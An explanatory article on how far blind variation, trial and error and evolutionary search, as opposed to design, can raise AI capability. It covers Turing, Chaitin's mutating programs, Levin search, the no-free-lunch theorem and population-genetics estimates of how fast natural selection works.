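# Whether random search and trial and error can make AI more intelligent

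## What counts as random search, trial and error, and design

Random search means making changes to something without knowing which will help, testing them, and keeping the ones that improve it. Trial and error is the everyday name for much the same practice, and biological evolution works in a similar way without anyone directing it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the question is how much of the improvement in systems' abilities might come from random changes, accidents and trial and error rather than deliberate design. The answer matters for forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's improvements make it better at improving itself or its successors. If undirected changes are enough, people could increase machine intelligence without understanding it.

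Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, often many billions, are the network's weights, and what the network does depends on them. Engineers set the weights mainly by gradient descent, which calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the network's error, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It writes text, including computer code, by predicting one piece after another. Pretraining, the long first stage, adjusts the weights to predict enormous amounts of existing text. Post-training adjusts them further so that the model follows instructions or completes tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare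 systems. A capability advance is a change that lets a system do tasks it could not do before, or do others markedly better. A higher benchmark score is the usual, though imperfect, evidence of one.

### Turing's comparison with evolution

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers working for fifty years might write a program that could pass for human in conversation, if none of their work was wasted. To get there faster, he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. Nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, and try another.

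Turing set this procedure beside evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. Turing hoped that the experimenter would be faster, for two reasons. Survival is a slow way of measuring an advantage, and an intelligent judge should be able to speed it up. The experimenter is also "not restricted to random mutations": someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it. (Turing already had the idea in 1948, when, as Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming records, he wrote of a "genetical or evolutionary search" with survival value as its criterion.)

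One of Turing's reasons is about testing changes and the other is about coming up with them. The distinction is useful because a process can be sophisticated at one and crude at the other.

### Generating, testing and keeping

Any search of this kind has three parts: a generator that produces candidates, an evaluator that scores them, and a rule for choosing which to keep and where to start the next attempt. The proposal distribution gives the probability of each candidate the generator might produce. A trial consists of generating and testing one candidate, and the hit rate is the probability that one trial yields an improvement of a stated size.

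*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) formalizes this for searches over programs, prompts and plans. Each candidate *x* has a true quality *f*(*x*), which the search can observe only through a noisy score. A mutation operator gives the probability of moving from *x* to each new candidate *y*, and the search accepts *y* if its score is higher. The probability of acceptance is therefore the probability that the difference in noise is smaller than the true difference *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*), so the search sometimes accepts a worse candidate. Without scoring, repeated mutation settles into an equilibrium mix of candidates, and any improvement over that mix comes from testing candidates and keeping those that score higher.

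Small changes to the keeping rule matter too, even when the generator and the noise stay the same. If the search rescores the current candidate before each comparison, a lucky score does no lasting harm. If it instead stores the score with which the candidate won its place, that score is likely to be too high, and the search can reject better candidates for a long time.

Researchers can also swap the generator and leave the rest in place. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) describes a system that searches for formulas to fit data, using a language model to revise them. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the model with a standard random operator, which swaps a randomly chosen piece of a formula for a randomly generated one. Averaged over five runs on each of two datasets, the language model's revisions led to more accurate formulas. The test is small, but it shows that changing the generator alone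 can affect the results.

The word "random" describes only this generating part. The biologist Richard Dawkins, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, defined selection as "the non-random selection of randomly varying replicating entities". Dawkins also distinguished one-off selection from cumulative selection, in which each generation builds on the ones before. In a search, cumulative selection means keeping each improvement and starting the next trial from it rather than from scratch. The surviving versions move steadily towards whatever the evaluator rewards, even though no single change has an aim.

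"Blind" describes the generator more accurately than "random" does. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, and Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, concedes having been wrong to treat blind variations as random. Simonton measures blindness by a quantity *v*, from 0 to 1, which is how much the person knows about an idea's usefulness before trying it. An idea with *v* = 0 is completely blind. A scan that tries every setting of a dial in order is blind even though it involves no chance. Undirected search, or blind search, generates candidates without regard to which are likely to succeed. Directed search uses knowledge, a model or a gradient to make success more likely than blind choice would.

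Turing's own example shows that chance itself matters little. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, one can count up from 51 or pick numbers at random. Turing thought the random method better for a learning machine, since it needs no record of past attempts and cannot get stuck in a long initial stretch without solutions. In this puzzle, however, counting is faster. It reaches the only answer, 81, on the 31st try, while random picks with repetition would need 149 tries on average. Turing's argument for the random method assumed that there were many satisfactory solutions, which he thought probable for learning machines.

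### From blind guessing to design

The main kinds of search differ in how much direction the generator has.

| Kind of search | Where the next candidate comes from | What happens after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Independent guessing | A fresh draw from the same distribution every time | The score has no effect on the next draw |
| Random mutation with selection | A random change to a candidate that has already done well | A better candidate becomes the new starting point |
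| Gradient descent | A small step in the direction that, by calculation, lowers the error | Usually every step stands, with no separate selection |
| Language model as generator | A revision the model writes after reading the current candidate and often its score | Better candidates feed into later prompts |
| Design | A change whose effect someone has predicted from an understanding of the system | The result confirms the prediction or counts against it |

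Neither independent guessing nor random mutation uses information about which change will help. But mutation tries small changes to something that already works, which helps when good candidates are close together but helps little when they are scattered.

Gradient descent uses much more information than a search that sees only scores. Turing remarked that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments cannot convey more information than the number of rewards and punishments given, and the same limit applies to such a search. Gradient descent gets a separate correction for every weight at every step. However, it has no account of why the correction works, and it needs an error that varies smoothly with the weights, so it cannot be applied directly to, say, the text of a computer program.

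Language models can rewrite candidate solutions, including programs. Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, regard a model used this way as a "learned proposal operator" rather than a source of blind changes. The model may still guide the search in the wrong direction. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the concern that such a model pulls programs towards familiar forms in its training data.

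These are points on a continuous scale, and one system has the scale built in as a dial. *ECCO* (2026) describes a search over the optimization steps that a compiler (the program that translates source code for a machine) can apply. It chooses each step *p* with probability

P(*p*) = ε · 1/|V| + (1 − ε) · q(*p*),

where |V| is the number of available steps and q(*p*) is a preference that combines a language model's plan with the step's average past benefit. At ε = 1 the choice is uniform and blind. As ε falls towards 0, the preference takes over. Any value above 0 leaves every step possible, so the search can still recover when the model's plan is wrong.

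Brandenberger and colleagues show how much a position on this scale matters in a very simple case, where a candidate is just a number and that number is its score. Guessing draws each number from a standard bell curve. Mutation multiplies the current number by μ and adds random noise. If μ is below 1, so that changes tend to lose part of what the parent had, the best score after *n* trials grows only in proportion to √(log *n*), the same rate as independent guessing, though possibly with a better constant. If μ equals 1, it grows in proportion to *n*. If μ is above 1, it grows exponentially. The result for μ = 1 is surprising because the noise has no direction, and selection alone turns it into steady progress. But setting μ to 1 assumes that changes are harmless on average, which is generous, since most random edits to a working program break it.

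Design is at the far end of the scale because someone has a reason, before the test, to expect this particular change to work. Designers still need to test their changes because they are often wrong.

### Hard cases

Suppose a programmer mistypes a number and the network trains better as a result. The change was as blind as it could be, because nobody even meant it as a trial. In Simonton's terms, such an accident has no prior probability, no prior knowledge behind it, and full usefulness. It becomes an improvement only if competent people with a good evaluator notice the score, find the cause and keep the change. Once someone has confirmed it, anyone can repeat it on purpose.

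Random hyperparameter search is partly blind and partly designed. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers fix before training, such as the size of each gradient-descent step. The search draws them at random, but within ranges chosen by people who know which settings matter and roughly what values are reasonable. Other methods use earlier results to guide later trials. CMA-ES, a classical optimization algorithm, keeps a running estimate of where good settings lie and how widely to sample around them. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared such methods with language-model agents at tuning a small language model on a fixed computing budget. The classical methods consistently did better within a fixed search space. The language models had knowledge of the field but struggled to keep track of earlier trials. A hybrid that gave a language model access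 to CMA-ES's running estimate did best, so knowledge of the field and a record of earlier results evidently guide a search in different ways.

A researcher might try ten variants with no theory about which will work. Simonton discusses a close parallel, James Watson fitting together models of the four DNA bases. Watson knew that one of four available combinations had to be right, which puts *v* at about ¼ for each. For the ten variants, *v* would be 1/10 each if one were guaranteed to work, and lower without that guarantee. The choice among the ten is nearly blind, but the researcher passed over countless possible changes to arrive at them. "Trial and error" describes the order of trying well enough, but it leaves out the expertise used to choose the variants.

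Some philosophers would also ask where that expertise came from. Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation*, following Campbell, holds that the knowledge guiding a choice itself came from earlier trial and error, and that all non-blindness should be explained this way. The standard objection is that people do not produce hypotheses the way nature produces mutations. Stein and Lipton, in *Where Guesses Come From*, grant that much human guessing has direction, which they attribute to heuristics, but argue that the analogy with evolution still holds. Campbell's account may well be right as history, but it is not much use for classifying searches, because it would make every piece of engineering a case of blind search and leave nothing to compare it with. The workable test is what knowledge shaped the candidate when it was produced, wherever that knowledge came from.

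### What a search can improve

The four main targets of search in AI are the weights of a network, the learning method (the training rule) or architecture (the arrangement of layers), the software around a finished model, and the process that finds improvements.

Recent surveys draw the sharpest boundary between a model's weights and the software around it. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent, a system that acts through a language model, as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo than changing the weights, which takes more computing and affects the model's behaviour as a whole. Many systems alter only the scaffold, but *SIA* (2026) presents one that alters both. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*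 (2026), "architecture" means the way an agent's software organizes its work, not the layers of a neural network.

The process that finds improvements includes the generator, the evaluator, the keeping rule and the tools researchers use to build them. A change to this process is a meta-level improvement if it makes later improvements require fewer resources, happen faster or become more likely to be found. An object-level improvement makes the system better at its tasks without changing how it finds improvements. (Ren and colleagues use "meta-level" more loosely, for any skill with which an agent edits its own configuration, even if the edit only helps it with its current task.) The target of a change doesn't determine which kind of improvement it is. For example, new weights that make a model better at programming are an object-level improvement for a customer who wants a website, but they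 are also a meta-level improvement if the model writes the candidates in a search for better AI programs.

A meta-level gain also doesn't have to lead to many more. Yampolskiy's *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 percent and the second by 3 percent, and after a few more passes it would find no further improvements.

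## How fast undirected search can go in theory

Suppose that every trial in a blind search succeeds with the same probability *p*, its hit rate, whatever happened before. The search always spends one trial, and with probability 1 − *p* it ends up back where it started. The average wait *T* therefore satisfies

T = 1 + (1 − p)T,

which gives T = 1/p. The probability of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − p)^n, which for small *p* is close to e^(−pn).

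If each trial has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the first success takes a million trials on average. There is a 37 percent chance that the first million trials all fail, and reaching a 95 percent chance of success takes about three million. The chance of succeeding a thousand times faster than average, within the first thousand trials, is only about one in a thousand. Running many searches in parallel brings success sooner but doesn't reduce the number of trials needed.

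Undirected search is a little faster if it never repeats a candidate. If *n* of |X| candidates succeed, guessing with repetition takes |X|/*n* trials on average, while Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives an average of (|X| + 1)/(*n* + 1) for search without repetition. Avoiding repeats therefore reduces the average number of trials by at most a factor of two.

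Cumulative selection can save far more. Suppose an advance needs five separate changes, each with a one in a thousand chance of appearing in a given trial. If the evaluator rewards each change as it arrives, the search needs about 1,000 trials per change, or 5,000 in total. If the changes help only when all five are present, they must appear in the same trial. Their probabilities then multiply, so the search needs an average of 1,000^5, or 10^15, trials.

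### One hundred bits

A puzzle with a hidden string of 100 zeros and ones shows the same contrast. Someone who guesses the whole string each time has a hit rate of 1/2^100 and needs about 1.3 × 10^30 trials, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion trials a second.

Now let the score be the number of correct bits. The search flips one randomly chosen bit at a time and keeps the change if the score goes up. When *k* bits are wrong, *k* of the 100 possible flips help, so the hit rate is *k*/100 and the average wait is 100/*k*. From a start with every bit wrong, the total is

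100/100 + 100/99 + … + 100/2 + 100/1 ≈ 519.

Later bits take more trials to get right. The first 50 bits take about 69 trials and the last one takes 100, because most flips of a nearly correct string make it worse. Starting from a random string, with about half the bits already right, saves only about 69 trials. Choosing bits at random slows the search. A search that flips each bit once, from left to right, is just as undirected and finishes in 100 trials.

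The search's speed depends on partial credit. Suppose the generator and target stay the same, but the evaluator now gives a score of 1 for the exact string and 0 for anything else, like a combination lock. From the all-wrong start, no single flip raises the score, so a search that keeps only gains never moves. If it also accepts changes that leave the score unchanged, it wanders at random and needs about 2^100 trials, the same as guessing.

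Most real problems are somewhere between these extremes. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, analyses searches that learn about a candidate only through its score, and defines the "coupling width" κ as the largest number of choices that must all change together before the score moves. In one family of puzzles with *k* binary choices, the score rises only when a whole block of κ choices is right. Silva proves that even the best possible search by score then needs, on average,

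1 + (k/κ)(2^κ − 1)/2

trials. For 100 choices the formula gives these figures:

| Choices that must be right together (κ) | Fewest trials on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 10 | 5,116 |
| 20 | 2.6 million |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 6.3 × 10^29 |

These are minimums for any strategy, including blind search, because every score is the same until all κ choices are right, so each failed attempt rules out only one combination. The numbers grow faster with more options per choice. If each choice has 53 alternatives, as with the operations in Silva's programs, there are about 149,000 ways to change three choices together and 418 million ways to change five.

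The limit applies only to searches that use only scores. In another of Silva's examples, the score doesn't change until the whole program is right, so searching by score takes exponential time. But the first number in the target sequence encodes the program, and anyone who reads that number can recover the program with a few arithmetic operations per choice.

### Chaitin's mutating programs

The bit-string puzzle ends when the search reaches a fixed target. In *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (2010), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin studied a search that can improve forever. Each "organism" is a computer program that outputs one whole number, and the larger the number, the fitter the organism. There is only one organism at a time, and a random mutation produces a new program, which replaces the old one if it outputs a larger number.

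Chaitin measures progress with the Busy Beaver function. BB(N) is the largest number that any program of at most N bits can output, and it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. In his model, a mutation is itself a program that takes the current organism as input and outputs a new one. A mutation *n* bits long has probability 2^(−n), so shorter mutations are more likely.

Chaitin proves three results about how many mutations it takes to reach a fitness of about BB(N).

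Exhaustive search takes time of order 2^N. Some mutation of about N bits replaces the current organism, whatever it is, with the program that outputs BB(N). This mutation has a probability of about 2^(−N), so by the waiting-time formula it turns up after about 2^N trials, and each additional bit doubles the wait.

If someone chooses the mutations, the time to reach BB(N) is proportional to N. The proof uses the halting probability Ω, which is the chance that a program written by tossing coins eventually stops. Running programs and adding 2^(−length) for each one that stops gives a total that approaches Ω from below. Each of Chaitin's organisms contains a number ρ below Ω, and outputs how many halting programs it takes for the total to reach ρ. The output grows as ρ gets closer to Ω, and is about as large as BB(N) once the first N bits of ρ are correct. The chosen mutations add 1/2, then 1/4,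 then 1/8 and so on to ρ. If an addition overshoots Ω, the new program runs forever and the search discards it, so each mutation settles one more bit of Ω. This is like weighing an object with a set of weights, each half as heavy as the last, and removing any that tips the scale.

Random mutations with cumulative selection take roughly N² trials. Random mutation produces the same useful mutations, and they aren't rare. A program for the instruction "add 2^(−k)" needs only a fixed part plus the number *k*, which takes about log *k* bits. Its probability is therefore roughly 1/*k*, up to a logarithmic factor, so the average wait is roughly *k* trials. The search has to try the mutation for *k* = 1, then *k* = 2, and so on up to N. These waits sum to about 1 + 2 + … + N, which is of order N². (Chaitin's full estimate has an extra factor slightly larger than log N.) Mutations that arrive out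 of order do no harm, because the search never accepts a smaller number.

For N = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, exhaustive search takes about 10^30 trials, random evolution about 10,000 and design about 100. Chaitin concludes that random evolution behaves much more like design than like exhaustive search. The N² result is only an upper limit on the time random evolution needs, so it might be as fast as design. Chaitin lists it as an unsolved problem whether random evolution can be proved slower.

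The result depends on two very generous assumptions. One is an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer program can answer. Comparing two organisms requires knowing whether each will ever stop, which no program can decide in general. The search also uses the oracle to throw out mutations that would themselves run forever, a use Chaitin calls questionable. All the new information comes from the oracle's answers, at one bit of Ω each. The oracle therefore contributes at least as much to the speed as the mutations do, and no benchmark or human judge could replace it.

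The other assumption is a rich supply of mutations. In Chaitin's earlier models, where mutations changed a few neighbouring bits at a time, the only result for random mutation was the exponential one. The improvement came from letting a mutation be any program, including one that measures its parent's fitness and calculates a better successor. The search still draws these mutations blindly, but they are very different from random edits to a line of code. Chaitin also asks how sophisticated the mutations in real organisms can be.

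Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2017), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, tried a version that a computer can run. Their targets were small grids of zeros and ones, and the score was the number of cells that differed from the target, as in the 100-bit puzzle. Some searches chose uniformly among the possible changes, while others favoured changes that left the grid with a simple pattern. The bias towards simplicity reduced the number of trials when the target was regular. The researchers expected it to help less as the target became more random, since a preference for patterns is useful only if the target has one. Their count of trials also left out the work of calculating the biased probabilities, which took the most computation. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* reports that most experts doubt that biological evolution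 works this way, partly because nobody knows what in nature would produce the bias.

### Levin search

Both models rely on the idea that a random program is much more likely to produce orderly output than choosing the output itself at random. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a monkey at a keyboard. The chance of randomly typing the first 15,000 digits of π on a numeric keypad is 1 in 10^15,000. A C program that prints those digits can be as short as 133 characters, and the chance of typing it on a keyboard with 95 characters is about 1 in 10^263, which is far higher but still too low for it to happen in practice.

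In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way of searching through programs that is, in one sense, the best possible. It suits problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a number. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each a share of the computing time equal to 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. It checks each program's output and stops at the first correct solution. A program that never stops doesn't keep the others from running, because it uses only its own share of the time.

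The search works in rounds. It runs every sufficiently probable program for a limited time, then doubles the limits and starts again. It therefore tries short, fast programs first and longer ones only after the simpler ones have failed.

If a program of ℓ bits would find and check the solution in *t* steps, Levin search needs at most about 2^ℓ × *t* steps, because it gives that program one step in every 2^ℓ. The factor 2^ℓ depends on the length of the program, not on the size of the problem. So as the number of digits increases, the time Levin search takes to factor a number grows at the same rate as the time the best factoring method takes, even if nobody knows that method.

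The drawback is the size of the constant factor, which is about a million for a 20-bit program. Silva gives a quite short program, 74.5 bits long, that generates 500 digits of a chaotic sequence called Rule 30, and its factor is about 2.7 × 10^22. Even if the program needed only one step and the computer took a billion steps a second, the bound on the search time would be more than 800,000 years. Hutter found an alternative that reduces the factor to 5 and also covers problems whose answers are slow to check. But it must search for a mathematical proof that a faster program is correct, which adds a fixed amount of time that roughly doubles with each extra bit of proof length.

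The constant can shrink if the search uses some knowledge of which programs are likely to work. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves that if a learned model describes a solution in Δ fewer bits, a search guided by the model finds it 2^Δ times faster. A description 10 bits shorter makes the search about a thousand times faster, and one 20 bits shorter makes it about a million times faster. Silva proves that each bit of structure built into a search can at most halve the number of candidates left to test, under conditions that include there being only one program that solves the problem and a pass-or-fail score.

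Silva's own system makes this trade by working out part of each program from the data before testing anything. It recovered programs for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, many of them duplicates, but it misses almost all of the possible programs that its method of inference can't construct.

#### A maze and a four-line program

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, tested a restricted version of Levin search on a maze of 39 by 38 squares, where the shortest path to the goal took 127 steps. The simulated agent could sense only whether the squares ahead, to its left and to its right were free, so many places looked the same to it. Its programs used nine instructions. Eight were variants of "walk forward until the left side is free, then turn left", with different conditions and turns,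 and the ninth jumped back to an earlier line. Hitting a wall ended the attempt.

Levin search found a solution after 97,395,311 steps. The solution was a program of four instructions that amounted to walking forward to the fifth opening on the left and turning left, repeated six times. Random search did not reach the goal within a billion steps in any of five runs.

The comparison is less favourable to Levin search than it looks. The random search chose one instruction at a time until the agent hit a wall or reached the goal, and the researchers withheld the jump instruction so that it couldn't loop forever. It had to produce a long path by luck, while Levin search only had to find a short description of that path. The winning program had a probability of 2.65 × 10^(−7), so drawing complete programs at random would find it about once in 3.8 million attempts. If each attempt lasted about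 26 steps on average, this would also take about 97 million steps. Levin search's advantage came from searching through programs that can repeat instructions, and probably owed little to trying them in a fixed order.

Information made an even larger difference. Schmidhuber and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from experience how good each action is in each situation. When the agent could tell exactly where it was, Q-learning solved the maze in about 695,000 steps on average, 140 times fewer than Levin search. With limited senses like those in the main experiment, it failed within a billion. (The researchers went on to let Levin search adjust its probabilities after each success, and added a rule for undoing adjustments that stopped paying off.)

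### Whether intelligence needs true randomness

Levin search uses no randomness, yet for problems with checkable solutions it eventually matches the speed of any program to within a constant factor. This is strong evidence against the view, held by some people, that general intelligence requires true randomness, meaning events such as radioactive decay that no calculation determines.

The guarantee covers only programs, and a truly random process isn't a program. But any random search that succeeds has used some finite string of coin tosses, and a deterministic program with that string written into it would succeed in the same way. Levin search would eventually reach that program, though the wait could be enormous, because every coin toss written into the program doubles the constant. True randomness is therefore not required in principle, though it might still make a search faster.

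The successes of random search in computing don't support the claim either. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) points out that essentially all computer algorithms are deterministic. These algorithms get their "random" numbers from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value.

Unpredictability does help in one situation, when an opponent arranges the candidates. Suppose 500,000 of a million candidates are improvements. If the opponent knows the order in which a search will test them, the opponent can put all the failures first, and the search needs 500,001 trials to find an improvement. Random picks find one in two trials on average. Turing similarly worried about long stretches without solutions. But an ordinary random-number formula gives the same protection, as long as the opponent can't predict it. Most problems in science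 and engineering also have no opponent arranging the candidates. In the 100-bit puzzle and in Chaitin's model, a suitable fixed order beats a random one.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A well-known theorem seems to imply that blind search can never be powerful. Let X be a finite set of candidates, Y a finite set of scores, and F the set of all functions *f* that assign a score to every candidate. A search algorithm chooses each new candidate from those it hasn't yet tried, using only the candidates and scores it has already seen. Y(f, m, a) is the sequence of scores that algorithm *a* obtains in its first *m* trials on *f*, and *c* is any measure of performance based on that sequence. The theorem, which Wolpert and Macready proved and Igel and Toussaint state in this form, is that for any two algorithms *a* and *b*, any *m*, any *c* and any value *k*,

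Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))).

Both sums run over every *f* in F, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. The equation means that *a* achieves any given performance on exactly as many problems as *b* does. Every algorithm therefore has the same average performance if all problems are equally likely.

A tiny case shows why. With four candidates and scores of 0 or 1, there are 16 possible functions. Once a search has tested three candidates, exactly two of the 16 still fit what it has seen. One gives the last candidate a 0 and the other gives it a 1. The earlier scores offer no clue about which is right, and the same holds at every step, so no way of using those scores can help. Over all possible problems, Wolpert and Macready conclude, a search that climbs towards better scores does no better than one that deliberately heads for worse ones, and neither does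 better than random picking. (The theorem counts only new candidates. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that it fails for searches that may return to old ones, as simple mutation often does.)

The argument against blind search is that it has no knowledge of its problem, and without such knowledge no method beats random guessing on average. Random guessing is hopeless when there are 2^100 candidates, so, on this argument, any success must come from knowledge that a designer put in. William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, used the no-free-lunch theorem in a book and claimed in its subtitle that a certain kind of complexity "cannot be purchased without intelligence". According to Wikipedia's *No-free-lunch theorem*, Wolpert replied that Dembski had misapplied the theorem and that his treatment of it was "written in jello".

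One difficulty with using the No Free Lunch theorem to rule out powerful blind search is that the theorem covers every algorithm that learns from scores, including those that experts design carefully. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) extends the reasoning to scientists. If one scientist draws better theories than another from the same data in some possible universes, that scientist draws worse ones in the rest. The same argument would therefore rule out science too.

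The usual reply is that real problems aren't drawn uniformly from all possible functions. Igel and Toussaint describe exactly when the theorem applies to a smaller set of problems. The set must be closed under permutation, which means that shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates always gives another problem in the set. In the combination-lock version of the 100-bit puzzle, one string scores 1 and all others score 0. Shuffling the scores gives another lock, so the theorem applies, and every search that avoids repetition needs (2^100 + 1)/2 trials on average. In the version with partial credit, similar strings have similar scores, and shuffling destroys this pattern. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and flipping one bit at a time works very well.

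Igel and Toussaint argue that realistic problems usually resemble the second version in this respect. This holds if, for example, neighbouring candidates never differ in score by the largest possible amount, or if the problem has fewer than the maximum number of local optima (candidates better than all their neighbours). They also extend the theorem to cases where some problems are more likely than others, and show that a randomly chosen probability distribution has zero probability of meeting the theorem's conditions.

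Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make a similar case about machine learning. A related theorem implies that, over all possible ways of labelling data with two labels, every learner's predictions about unseen examples are right half the time on average. Almost all of those labellings are patternless. At most one string of bits in about 500,000 has a description 20 or more bits shorter than itself. By contrast, the researchers compressed the labels of many real datasets far below their original size. They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, and that language models do so even with random, untrained weights. Networks built for images made useful predictions from tables of data about airline delays and clicks on advertisements. A general preference for simplicity evidently suits many kinds of problem, including some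 that the network was not designed for.

Wolpert doesn't accept that this refutes the theorem. Assuming that simple patterns are more likely means assuming a particular distribution of problems, and the theorem has always allowed some algorithms to do better once a distribution is given. Knowing only that the real distribution isn't uniform doesn't help, because all algorithms again perform equally when averaged over all possible distributions. Wolpert shows that an algorithm's expected performance is the sum of its results on all problems, each weighted by that problem's probability, so it depends on how well the algorithm is matched to the problems it actually meets.

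Wolpert is right that a blind search comes with no guarantee, but that isn't enough to argue against blind search, because a search can fit its problems without containing any knowledge of them. Flipping single bits works whenever small changes tend to have small effects on the score, whether or not anyone knew that in advance. A designer can also fit a search to a problem. Wolpert presumes that thousands of person-years of research have done this for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. How often a good fit arises without such work is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

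## Biological evolution as evidence that undirected search can produce intelligence

Biological evolution is the best-known blind search that fitted its problem without anyone arranging the fit, and human intelligence is one of its products. The argument from evolution to machines runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. The variation it selected from was undirected.
3. A computer can run a comparable process at a feasible cost.
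4. So undirected search can produce intelligence in machines.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce it too "before long", meaning within centuries. People should be much faster because, unlike evolution, they have some forethought.

Chalmers's conclusion is broader than the one above because it covers every method people might use. If an engineer built an intelligent machine entirely by design, Chalmers would be right, but this wouldn't be evidence that undirected search works. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate the two ideas in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Their "argument from problem difficulty" takes evolution's success as a sign that intelligence can't be very hard to find, whatever the method. Their "argument from evolutionary algorithms" is that computers will soon be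 fast enough to repeat what natural selection did. Only the second argument supports undirected search, and it depends on the premise that computers will be fast enough.

Chalmers notes that someone could resist the argument from evolution by saying that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complex to copy, or an enormous amount of luck. To make the disagreement clearer, he rewords the premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes in extraordinary luck must then reject that premise openly, but the rewording provides no evidence about how much luck there was.

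### What evolution had to work with

Biologists agree that the human brain evolved, though much of what an adult can do comes from teaching and culture. So evolution had to produce a brain that learns well, much like Turing's child machine.

The variation was also undirected, in that a mutation doesn't become more likely because it would be useful, although some kinds of mutation are more common than others. But a mutation's effect depends on how the genome is organized, and evolution shaped that organization too. For example, a single mutation shortens all four of a dachshund's legs, and the legs still work. Flipping random bits in a program produces much worse mutations. Shulman and Bostrom cite an argument by the computer scientist Eric Baum that the genome's organization is itself a valuable representation for an evolutionary search. Real genomes may therefore offer something like the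 rich supply of mutations in Chaitin's model, though nobody knows how much.

Baum also estimated, very roughly, that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Even the larger number is only about 2^133, so that many independent guesses could be expected to find one particular string of about 133 bits, or 66 letters of DNA. The human genome has about three billion letters. The comparison is loose because many different genomes would produce an intelligent animal. Baum's conclusion that evolution didn't work by brute force still holds, though, and evolution's success is evidence for cumulative selection.

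### How slowly a useful mutation spreads

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used textbook formulas to show how slow natural selection is. In the example that Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, works through, carriers of a new mutation have on average 1.03 times as many children as other members of the population. The advantage *s* is therefore 0.03, which is large for a mutation. The probability that the mutation spreads to everyone is

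P ≈ 2s = 0.06.

The other 94 percent of the time, the mutation dies out, usually within a few generations, while it has so few carriers that chance can remove them all. The 2*s* comes from assuming that the number of children per carrier follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent events) with an average of 1 + *s*. A carrier's line of descent dies out only if all its children's lines do, so the survival probability P satisfies 1 − P = e^(−(1+*s*)P). For small *s*, the solution is about 2*s*.

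If the mutation does spread, the time it takes in a population of *N* is

T ≈ 2 ln(N)/s.

Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers of a mutation to non-carriers by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the mutation's advantage. In a population of *N*, the ratio must grow from about 1/*N* to about *N*, a factor of *N*², which takes about ln(*N*²)/*s* generations. For a population of 100,000 and *s* = 0.03, that is 768 generations. A population five times as large needs only 107 more, because the time depends on the logarithm of *N*. A smaller advantage slows the spread far more. With *s* = 0.01 and a population of a million, it takes 2,763 generations.

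The wait for a suitable mutation can be longer than the time it takes to spread. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million letters of DNA, a given letter mutates somewhere in the population about once every 100 generations. If each occurrence has a 6 percent chance of spreading, the average wait for one that spreads is about 1,700 generations. That mutation then takes another 921 generations to spread.

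A mutation that depends on another is less likely to spread while the other is rare. Yudkowsky supposes that mutation B gives a 5 percent advantage to animals that also carry mutation A, and none to the rest. While only 1 percent of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 percent. Once every animal carries A, the chance is 10 percent. In practice, B spreads only after A is common, and the next mutation only after B is common, so a complex organ takes millions of years to evolve.

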